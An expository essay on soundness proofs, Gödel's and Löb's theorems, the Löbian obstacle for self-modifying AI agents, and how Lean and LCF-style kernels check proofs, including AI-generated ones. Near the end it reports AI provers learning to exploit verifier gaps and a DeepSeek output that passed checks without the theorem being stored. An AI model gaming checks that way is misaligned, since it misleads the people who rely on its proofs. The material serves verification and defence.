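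In a 1973 lecture with the same title, Michael Dummett distinguished persuading someone from explaining something to them. An argument meant to persuade starts from what the listener accepts and leads to what they doubt, so it fails if they have to use the doubted rule to follow it. But most people who read a soundness proof already accept modus ponens. They want to know why it works, and the definition of truth for "→" can explain this even though the explanation uses the rule.

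In lectures in the 1970s, Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty, which Romina Padró later named the adoption problem. Someone who has never inferred a particular case from a general statement might accept, when told, that every general statement implies each of its instances. He might also believe that all ravens are black. To conclude that "this raven is black", he would first have to apply what he was told to the statement about ravens, and that is itself an inference from a general statement to an instance. Kripke concluded that nobody could adopt such a rule merely by accepting a statement of it.

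Haack and Kripke seem right that a soundness proof cannot persuade someone who doubts or lacks the basic rules. The proof can still be a good test of a written system, because people who write a rule down wrongly usually still reason correctly. Someone who forgets to write the restriction on "for all" still observes it when reasoning about an arbitrary d, so the soundness proof fails for the written rule. If they also made the mistake in their reasoning, the proof would not reveal it.

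### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Mathematical theories add axioms to the logical rules. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. To prove PA sound, one shows that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and that the rules preserve truth.

PA cannot express this argument, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. As Artemov (2026) explains in *Provability of Consistency*, PA instead has a partial truth predicate for each n, which works for formulas up to complexity n, measured roughly by how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. For any given derivation, one of these predicates is enough, but no single predicate is enough for all derivations, because they can contain formulas of any complexity. Set theory can define truth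 for the natural numbers, and it proves that PA is sound.

Gödel's theorem rules out any other way for PA to prove even that it is consistent. Derivations are finite strings of symbols, so one can give each a code number and express claims about derivations as claims about numbers. For a theory T, the sentence Con(T) means that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T. The theorem states that T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. The formula for "provable in T" also has to behave properly. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the three usual conditions:

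1. If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable.
2. T proves that if A → B and A are provable, then B is provable.
3. T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The proof starts from a sentence G that is equivalent in T to "G is not provable in T". If T proved G, then by the first condition it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. Given all three conditions, this reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves that if T is consistent, G is not provable in T. Since "G is not provable in T" is equivalent to G, T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G by modus ponens, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

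The conditions exclude trick formulas, such as Grobner's example "x is provable, and x is not the sentence 0 = 1". T easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense, but the formula does not satisfy the conditions, and that proof does not show whether T is consistent.

Since soundness implies consistency, T cannot prove its own soundness either, and any theory that proves T's soundness must prove something that T cannot. Löb's theorem extends this limit to other claims of the form "if this is provable, it is true". Pure first-order logic is not affected, since it has no axioms of arithmetic. A structure with a single object is enough to show that it is consistent.

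A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but proving that theory consistent requires a still stronger one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, accept that this regress has no end, but they point out that mathematicians still benefit because everyone who proves theorems in T relies on the same unproved statement, that T is consistent, and logicians can study that statement by itself for many years.

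A proof of Con(T) in T would not reassure someone who seriously doubted T, because an inconsistent T would prove Con(T) along with everything else. The theorem therefore matters less to such a doubter than it did to David Hilbert, who had hoped in the 1920s to prove strong theories consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. If PA can express that reasoning, then that reasoning cannot prove the consistency of PA, let alone of set theory.

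### Artemov's dissent

The logician Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) argues that Hilbert understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D is free of contradictions. A proof of such a series, which Artemov calls a selector proof, consists of a procedure that produces a proof for each D and a proof that the procedure always works. He thinks mathematicians use such proofs all the time. For example, they show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a formula for the coefficients and proving that it is correct for any given pair.

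His procedure for PA uses the partial truth predicates. Given a derivation d, it finds the maximum complexity n of the formulas in d and selects the predicate for that n. Induction on the lines of d shows that every line satisfies this predicate. The formula 0 = 1 does not satisfy it, so d does not derive 0 = 1. PA proves that for every x this procedure produces a PA-proof that x does not code a derivation of 0 = 1.

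Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is stronger than what Hilbert meant. Hilbert was interested only in actual derivations. Some structures that satisfy the axioms of PA have extra objects after the ordinary numbers, and in some of these structures, one of the extra objects satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is then false in that structure, even though the object codes no actual derivation.

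However, selector proofs can be trivial. Given x, a procedure can check whether x codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If it does not, the procedure writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the procedure uses explosion to derive from that contradiction that x does not code one. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out on a mailing list in April 2019 that a weak theory of arithmetic can prove in this way that PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 proves each instance of its own consistency. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that Heck had misunderstood the proposal. In his 2026 paper, Artemov requires both an informal proof that shows why no derivation ends in a contradiction and a version of that proof in PA. The trivial procedure lacks the informal proof. He adds that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgement when they reject trick formulas for consistency.

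That seems a fair answer to Heck's example, but a more general difficulty remains. The selector proof shows that, for every x, PA proves that x does not code a contradiction. Concluding that no x codes a contradiction requires assuming that what PA proves about these cases is true, and someone who wonders whether PA is consistent cannot take this for granted. For any particular x, one can check directly whether it codes a contradiction, without the selector.

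*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency. The theorem also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA with the added axiom Con(PA) is consistent. Gadsby takes no position on whether selector proofs count as proofs of consistency.

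The extra objects also give no special reason to distrust Con(PA), because every general statement in PA covers them too. When PA proves that every number has some property, mathematicians still read the theorem as one about ordinary numbers. Read the same way, Con(PA) means exactly that no derivation of 0 = 1 exists in PA.

Artemov's informal argument should convince anyone who believes the axioms of PA, but so should the ordinary soundness proof. Gödel's theorem still seems to be the relevant limit on showing that no future derivation could end in a contradiction. Grobner, who extends Artemov's method to set theory, likewise treats a selector proof as weaker than a proof of Con(T).

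### A model of Lean's type theory

Because of Gödel's theorem, a proof that Lean's type theory is consistent must assume something that Lean cannot prove. Mario Carneiro gave such a proof in his master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019). He interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of the set for its type. The type of functions from X to Y becomes a set of functions. Lean treats a proposition as a type whose terms are its proofs, and Carneiro interprets it as a set with one member if true and none if false.

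The soundness proof is again an induction on derivations. It shows that whenever the rules assign a type to a term, the object that interprets the term belongs to the set that interprets the type. In the case for function application, f is a function from X to Y and a is a member of X, so f(a) is a member of Y. When X and Y interpret propositions, this is also the case for modus ponens. The empty set interprets the proposition False, so no derivation can prove False.

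Some of these sets have to be very large. Lean arranges its types in a series of universes, each a member of the next, and Carneiro interprets these universes using inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes that can't be reached from smaller ones, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining smaller sets when the number of sets combined is also smaller. The sets built up below an inaccessible cardinal form a structure in which all the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, are true. So if ZFC could prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent.

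Carneiro assumes that, for every whole number n, ZFC remains consistent with the added axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. He does not need to assume infinitely many at once, because a single derivation uses only finitely many universes. Set theorists consider this assumption modest by the standards of their field. A much weaker one would not be enough, because models of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals can be constructed in Lean.

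The thesis is about Lean 3. In *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a new checker for Lean, Carneiro (2024) warns that the soundness proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, which has additional rules. Lean 4's kernel accepts nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each tree consists of a list of trees. It also treats a record as equal by definition to the record rebuilt from its fields. Carneiro expects the main results to still hold with the rule for records, because the thesis already included a mild version of it for pairs. Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 dissertation covers some of the changes.

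Carneiro also found an error in the thesis's proof of unique typing, the claim that if a term has two types, the types are equal by definition. His proof divided derivations into numbered levels and required that substituting a term at level j into one at level i give a result at level max(i, j), but the result is only guaranteed to be at level i + j. He now calls unique typing a conjecture, along with several related claims, such as that two function types are equal by definition only if their corresponding parts are.

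According to Carneiro, the error does not affect soundness, because the thesis also describes a way to construct the model without unique typing. But a proof that the checking program is correct would need these conjectures in some form. As of 2024, he had also not yet defined exactly what Lean 4's theory should generate from a user's definition of an inductive type.

The case for the soundness of Lean 4's rules was therefore good but incomplete. The rules closely resemble ones that have a soundness proof, and the known differences seem unlikely to cause a contradiction. The error in the thesis is a reason for some caution about that proof too, since a specialist wrote it out in detail and still made a mistake in a technical lemma.

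### When consistency is enough

A relative consistency proof is useful even though a consistent theory can prove false statements, because consistency is enough to guarantee the truth of many important theorems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that a theory T proved the conjecture but it was false. Some even number would then be a counterexample, which one could verify by trying all the smaller primes. T includes enough arithmetic to carry out any such finite calculation, so it would also prove that the number is a counterexample, and would therefore be inconsistent. So if T is consistent and proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true.

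The argument works for any statement of the form "no case fails", as long as a program can check each case. Logicians call these Π1 statements. Kang and Kim apply the point to software. "No input ever makes this program violate its specification" is a Π1 statement if one can detect any violation by running the program for finitely many steps. Con(T) is another, since a program can check whether a given number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T.

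A consistent theory can still prove a false statement that something exists. Let T be PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, T is consistent too, because a contradiction in T would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, contrary to Gödel's theorem. But T proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, and no such number exists. Testing numbers one at a time never contradicts T, because T does not specify which number it is.

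Many famous conjectures combine the two forms. The twin prime conjecture states that for every number n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. If it were false, there would be a last such pair, but no finite calculation could show that a given pair was the last. A consistent theory might therefore prove the conjecture even if it were false.

To conclude from a Lean proof that Goldbach's conjecture is true, one thus needs to assume only that Lean's type theory is consistent. For Lean 3, this follows from Carneiro's assumption about ZFC. A Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture requires a stronger assumption. Carneiro's interpretation turns the proof into one in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals, so one must assume that this set theory proves no false arithmetic statements of the same logical form as the conjecture, which does not follow from its consistency.

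## Reasoners that must trust their own proofs

Someone who believes a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture also believes that Lean proves no false statements of this kind, which Lean itself cannot prove. People can believe this because they aren't limited to what Lean can prove, but a program that acts only on what it can derive in one deduction system can't rely on the same belief about that system.

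Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that reasons in a system S, which includes PA. M may perform a certain action only after it has proved a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant works, so it can conclude that A is provable in S. But to infer A from this, M needs the principle "if A is provable in S, then A", which logicians call a reflection principle. Without it, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

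### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that S can prove this principle for a sentence A only if S also proves A. Write □A for "A is provable in S". The derivation uses the three conditions on provability from Gödel's second theorem, and a sentence L that is equivalent in S to □L → A. L therefore means "if L is provable, then A". Suppose that S proves □A → A. It then proves each of these lines:

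| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | half of the equivalence that defines L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | first condition: S proves line 1, so it proves that line 1 is provable |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | second condition, from 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | second condition again, from 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | third condition |
| 6 | □L → □A | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | the reflection principle for A |
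| 8 | □L → A | from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | from 8, by the other half of the equivalence |
| 10 | □L | first condition, from 9 |
| 11 | A | from 8 and 10 |

The derivation works for any sentence A. If A is 0 = 1, line 7 is equivalent to the statement that S is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's theorem again. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the reflection principle for all its sentences. It can prove the principle only for its own theorems, where M doesn't need it. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture.

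### Successors that use weaker systems

Work on AI systems that improve themselves drew attention to the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) considers an agent that may build a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will meet some goal, such as safety. An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor much like itself, which could then approve another.

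The agent cannot give such a proof by working out in advance what a cleverer successor will do. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the Vingean principle. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe it was playing to win. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses this example and states the corresponding rule that proofs should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action it takes is safe".

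The obvious proof of this kind has three steps: the successor takes an action only if it has proved the action safe; whatever it proves is true; so every action it takes is safe. The second step is a reflection principle for the successor's deduction system, and if the agent uses the same system, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

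One way around it is to give each successor a weaker system. Let S₀ be PA, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ with the reflection principle for every sentence of Sₙ. All these systems are sound if PA is. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, and so on, but the chain ends at S₀ because an agent that uses S₀ can approve no successor of this kind. The deduction systems also get weaker while the agents are supposed to get better.

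One can also define an endless chain by giving up soundness. Let each system n consist of PA and the axiom "unless n codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in ZFC, whatever system n + 1 proves is true". If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for any given n that n codes no such derivation, so each system proves that the next one's theorems are true.

The systems are also consistent if ZFC is. To see this for system 0, suppose some number k coded a contradiction in ZFC. System k would then add nothing to PA, so it would be sound, and so would every system before it. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves that system 0 is consistent if ZFC is inconsistent. Now suppose system 0 were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that it is, and would therefore prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove this if it is consistent.

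But system 0 also proves that ZFC is inconsistent, because otherwise it could show that the chain is endless, and Gödel's theorem would apply again. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that used system 0 would therefore accept a false statement about it.

It is not clear that an agent should trust its successors completely. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. It may leave the job to tomorrow's successor if it can prove that the button will still be pressed, and the successor follows the same rule. An unrestricted reflection principle would let today's agent assume that whatever its successor proves is true. The agent could then reason that the successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, so the button will be pressed in either case. It therefore leaves the job to its successor, every successor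 does the same, and nobody ever presses the button.

### An implementation in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to HOL Light. Given a sentence φ, their program produces a machine-checked theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The two halves of this theorem concern two copies of higher-order logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a description of that logic written in outer HOL, where formulas are data and "provable" is a defined property of them.

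Ramana Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is sound. From this, an agent can conclude only that the inner formula, which is a piece of data, is true in some mathematical structure, but the agent needs φ itself. Fallenstein and Kumar's program therefore builds a model in which the inner formula means the same as φ. It gives each object of an outer type, such as each natural number, its own copy in a set in the model. It then works up from the smallest parts of the formula, proving at each step that the inner expression stands for the copy of what the outer expression stands for. For "the successor of x", it proves that the inner expression stands for the copy of x + 1. At the end, it has proved that the inner formula is true in the model exactly when φ holds. Together with the soundness theorem, this gives the reflection principle. The automation takes about 1,800 lines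 of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

The model needs a very large collection of sets, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type in outer HOL has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the kind of infinite size that Carneiro used to interpret Lean's universes. A model of HOL requires less than this, but set theorists know the assumption well, so it is easier to judge than a list of properties made up for the purpose. The program can then produce the theorem for any φ that does not mention this large type, even if φ is false. For 0 = 1, the theorem means only that inner HOL does not prove 0 = 1. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because proofs in inner HOL may not use the assumption about the cardinal.

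This also means that the principle cannot be used again inside inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version keeps the same replacement mechanism, including the same proof checker, the designers need to show only once that the checker is correct and its logic is sound. If a new version may change that mechanism, each version needs a reflection principle for proofs about the next. Outer HOL can handle proofs that assume n inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, only by assuming n + 1 of them, so each successor again has a weaker system.

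Fallenstein's technique of model polymorphism gets around this by making the number of cardinals a variable. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that for every t, if there are t such cardinals, then Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar's program shows that if inner HOL proves this, then for every t, if there are t + 1 such cardinals, Safe(t, v). Because installing v uses one update, it is enough to show that v is safe for t updates to show that the current version is safe for t + 1. So t + 1 cardinals suffice for t + 1 updates, and every new version can require the same kind of proof for its own successors.

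One must still assume at the start that there are enough cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of one inaccessible cardinal but fairly common in set theory.

They did not build a self-replacing system. An anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, noted that the paper has no case study and apparently no program that can check inner proofs. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed, and reported that the follow-up work was going slowly because HOL needed development. The paper is strong evidence that a proof assistant can handle reflection with an explicit extra assumption, but it is much less clear whether the method would work on a real operating system.

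### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver considered changing what M may act on, without changing the strength of the deduction system. The simplest change is to let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. M can then rely on its assistant, and can act when it knows that a proof exists but is too long to write out.

Other cases remain. M might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, even though the action would be justified either way. Or M might need to show that every number has some property, but be able to prove only that for each number there is a proof that it has the property. If S is consistent, the consistency of S is an example, as the trivial procedure that Heck used against Artemov shows. M also cannot simply ignore the words "is provable". PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing the references to provability turns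 this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

Weaver's solution is to add a predicate "assertible" to the language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a derivation in any particular system. One group of axioms states that if A, then A is assertible. Others state, for example, that "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are, and that "every number is P" is assertible exactly when each instance is. A final axiom states that all the main axioms are themselves assertible. The extended system then proves that all its own theorems are assertible, by induction on the lines of a derivation, as in an ordinary soundness proof.

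If M may act whenever it proves that its condition is assertible, the difficult cases are no longer a problem. If A is either true or provable, then A is assertible. And if every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement.

However, the system must not contain the principle that whatever is assertible is true. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but the first group of axioms implies that it is, so the system proves ¬L. If the system also had the principle "if L is assertible, then L", it could conclude that L is not assertible. That is L itself, so the system would be inconsistent. The law of excluded middle causes a similar problem, so Weaver uses intuitionistic logic for statements about assertibility.

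Weaver proves from outside the system that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The machine would therefore never act on a false arithmetical condition. The machine cannot prove this about itself, so the people who give it permission to act have to believe it instead. That seems reasonable, since they have to decide what the machine may act on anyway.

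### Trust in probabilities

Another response replaces truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. They showed that a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. P obeys a reflection principle: if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

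Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were less than 0.5, P would give probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 0.5. That statement is G, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were greater than 0.5, P would give probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is greater than 0.5, and so probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. P(G) is therefore exactly 0.5. This value causes no contradiction, because P gives probability 1 to P(G) being within any given positive distance of 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being less than 0.5.

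The proof shows that such a P exists without giving a way to compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that a coherent P satisfying the principle must assign probability zero to the combined statement that P is coherent and that a version of the principle holds. This result ended the hope of starting with a little confidence in the principle and increasing it step by step.

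*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a method, computable in principle, that receives a growing list of theorems and revises its probabilities for other sentences every day. Suppose a logical inductor currently assigns a low probability to a sentence φ. Conditional on its assigning φ a probability above 0.95 on some later day, its current probability for φ is still at least 0.95. This is a probabilistic counterpart of "if I prove it, it is true".

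The inductor's trust in its future beliefs has to be slightly imprecise. Consider a sentence which states that its own probability on a later day will be below 0.5. Given that this probability will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor assigns it a very low probability. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes this as limited-precision access to future beliefs.

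According to the same account, the inductor trusts the process that supplies its theorems in a weaker, finitary sense. For any computable bound, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will appear within that bound, but it never becomes certain that none will ever appear. The theorems about the inductor describe its behavior in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

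### Do practical reasoners need the principle?

Many critics think the obstacle matters little outside logic. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard points out that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. A proof about the physical world must also start from assumed probabilities, such as the probability that observations and memories are reliable. Hibbard regards these as arbitrary and concludes that such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. He makes an exception for pure mathematics, where proofs do not depend on observations.

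The Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers raised similar doubts. One thought that a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. Another suggested adding enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors.

Soares agreed with much of this. He thought good probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. He also accepted that a large finite number of successors helps "in a sense", but said MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference. He doubted heuristics would solve the problem, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable ideal probably won't work well either.

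The derivation of Löb's theorem partly supports this reply, since □ does not have to mean "provable". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the theorem to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which are used in many models of agents in game theory and computer science. These logics satisfy the three conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that an agent never believes a contradiction. Once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs, like L in the derivation, these assumptions make the logics inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this problem.

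But the standard logics describe agents who believe every consequence of their beliefs and always know what they believe. No person or program is like that, so the result is a better argument against those models than against ordinary reasoning. Logical induction also partly supports the critics, because it shows that a probabilistic reasoner can have a useful kind of self-trust without the exact principle.

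Current self-improving programs do not need the principle because they do not prove that their changes are improvements. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind kept the changes that scored best on software benchmarks, on the assumption that a high score predicts further improvement. Wang and colleagues found that it is often a poor predictor. Testing therefore also has a weakness as a way of choosing successors, but this weakness is unrelated to Löb's theorem.

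The critics' arguments have less force when the reasoner is a proof checker, because exact proof is its whole purpose. Even so, a designer can often avoid the obstacle by keeping one part of the system fixed. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should supply a proof with each change for a small, separate kernel to check. The kernel never changes, so the system never has to approve a replacement for its own checker, and its users have to trust only the kernel.

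## Small kernels and independent re-checking

A fixed kernel protects its users only if no other part of the system can declare a theorem proved. Most of the code in a proof assistant lies outside the kernel. It reads the user's text, searches libraries and runs tactics, and users write some of it themselves. In the 1970s Robin Milner found a way to run this code without trusting it, by using a programming language in which only the kernel can create theorems. Alternatively, the system can write out each proof in full so that a separate program can check it. This approach is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968.

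### Milner's protected type

Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972), stored whole proofs, which soon filled the memory. The computer could address little more than a megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared (Lawrence Paulson, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, 2022). The next version, Edinburgh LCF, kept only the theorems. Mike Gordon, who helped build it, compared it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones.

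If the system throws the steps away, something must prevent a program from writing down 0 = 1 and labelling it a theorem. Milner prevented this with types, which programming languages use to classify data as numbers, text and so on. He created a language called ML, in which a programmer can define a type whose values only certain functions can produce. Edinburgh LCF has such a type for theorems, named thm. A program can get a value of type thm only by taking an axiom or applying an inference rule to existing theorems, and ML rejects any program that tries to make one another way. *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Paulson's history of the field, quotes the system's manual as saying that this holds however complicated users' own procedures are.

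*Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) explains how the kernel implements the rule for "and". An ML function called CONJ takes the theorem that φ follows from the assumptions Γ and the theorem that ψ follows from the assumptions Δ, and returns the theorem that φ ∧ ψ follows from Γ and Δ together. Some functions must also check their inputs. The function for introducing "for all", for example, must signal an error if a step breaks the restriction on open assumptions.

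Tactics usually work backwards. To prove φ ∧ ψ, a tactic sets two smaller goals, φ and ψ, and once it has theorems for both, it must call CONJ to combine them. A faulty tactic therefore can't produce a false theorem, though it may fail to produce the one the user wanted. The same is true of an AI prover connected to such a system.

HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all use Milner's design. Their users have to trust the programming language as well as the kernel, because a program that gets around the type system can create a theorem without applying any rule. According to an email from Kubota to other researchers, the Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel has argued that HOL Light has a provably safe kernel but runs in an unsafe language, OCaml.

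### Proof objects and one step of modus ponens

An LCF system discards the steps of a proof, so an outsider has nothing to check later. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, whom Paulson quotes, define the de Bruijn criterion as being able to check proofs independently with a small program. The program reads only the proof object, which is the complete low-level derivation produced by the script's tactics, and ignores the script itself, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Someone who distrusts a proof and everyone who worked on it can write their own checking program, and then needs to trust only that program and the rules of the logic.

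In Lean and Rocq, the proof object is a term, and the kernel checks a proof by checking the term's type. Since a proposition is a type whose terms are its proofs, a proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Modus ponens consists of applying this function to a proof of A. Here is a proof that A implies (A → B) → B, where "λh. h a" means the function that takes h and returns h a:

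| Line | Term | Type | Rule | Open assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | A | variable | a |
| 2 | h | A → B | variable | h |
| 3 | h a | B | application, from 2 and 1 | a, h |
| 4 | λh. h a | (A → B) → B | abstraction, from 3 | a |
| 5 | λa. λh. h a | A → ((A → B) → B) | abstraction, from 4 | none |

The kernel receives the term on line 5 and computes the type of each part. At line 3, it finds the type of h and checks that it is a function type. It then finds the type of a and compares it with h's input type. Both are A, so h a has type B. Finally, it compares the type on line 5 with the stated theorem.

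Someone who tried to infer A from A → B and B, as in Haack's example of a fallacy, would have to supply a term of type A. No such term can be built from only a proof h of A → B and a proof b of B. If they submitted b itself, the kernel would reject it because its type is B.

Lean's application rule, as Carneiro states it, is more general than modus ponens. If f has type ∀x : α. β and e has type α, then f e has type β with e substituted for x. The type A → B is the special case of ∀x : A. B in which B doesn't mention x, so the kernel uses the same rule for modus ponens and ∀-elimination.

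Comparing two types takes more work than this example suggests, because types that look different can be equal by definition. A proof of P(4) is also a proof of P(2 + 2), so the kernel has to calculate 2 + 2 and, more generally, run user-defined functions. It also has to check users' definitions of new types. A kernel for Lean is therefore much larger than one that handles only the three rules in the table.

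### From an AI prover's file to a verdict

An AI prover returns a text file that contains a theorem and a proof, usually written with tactics. Lean first elaborates the file by filling in details the text leaves out and running the tactics, which produces a term. If the kernel accepts the term, two blue ticks appear next to the theorem in the editor.

According to Lean's reference manual, the ticks are enough for everyday work with honest authors. The manual recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs, a category in which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. An AI prover can produce misleading proofs without intending to deceive anyone. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the verifier used in training accepts unfinished proofs, new axioms or altered statements, the prover learns to exploit these gaps.

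The ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's users normally accept three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another makes related objects count as equal in a new type, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice.

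The list of axioms also shows whether a proof relied on compiled code. The native_decide tactic runs a compiled program and adds an axiom that makes the kernel accept the answer. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds Lean's compiler to the code that must be trusted. Such an axiom revealed that the proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) was bogus.

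Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a checking service, records that Lean changed the names of these axioms in version 4.29. An audit that looked for the old names would have missed the new ones, so it is safer to permit only the three standard axioms. Rute (2025) adds that an audit shouldn't rely on #print axioms, because that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

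A kernel check and an axiom audit can both pass even when the theorem is missing. On Lean Zulip (2025), the community's chat forum, Jason Rute described an output from a DeepSeek model that passed the editor, the normal build and lean4checker, a tool that runs stored proofs through the kernel again. Lean had never added the theorem to its stored results, so lean4checker had no proof of it to check. A reliable check has to start from the intended theorem and look for a proof of it.

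### Comparator and FrontierMath Erdős

Lean's *Comparator*, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, works this way. The person who wants the proof writes a trusted file, called Challenge, with the statement and no proof. The prover returns a file called Solution. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what code in the file can do to the rest of the computer.
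2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as data.
3. It compares the theorem's statement in the two files, along with every definition on which the statement depends.
4. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that is not on the permitted list.
5. It runs the solution's definitions and proofs through Lean's kernel again, from scratch.

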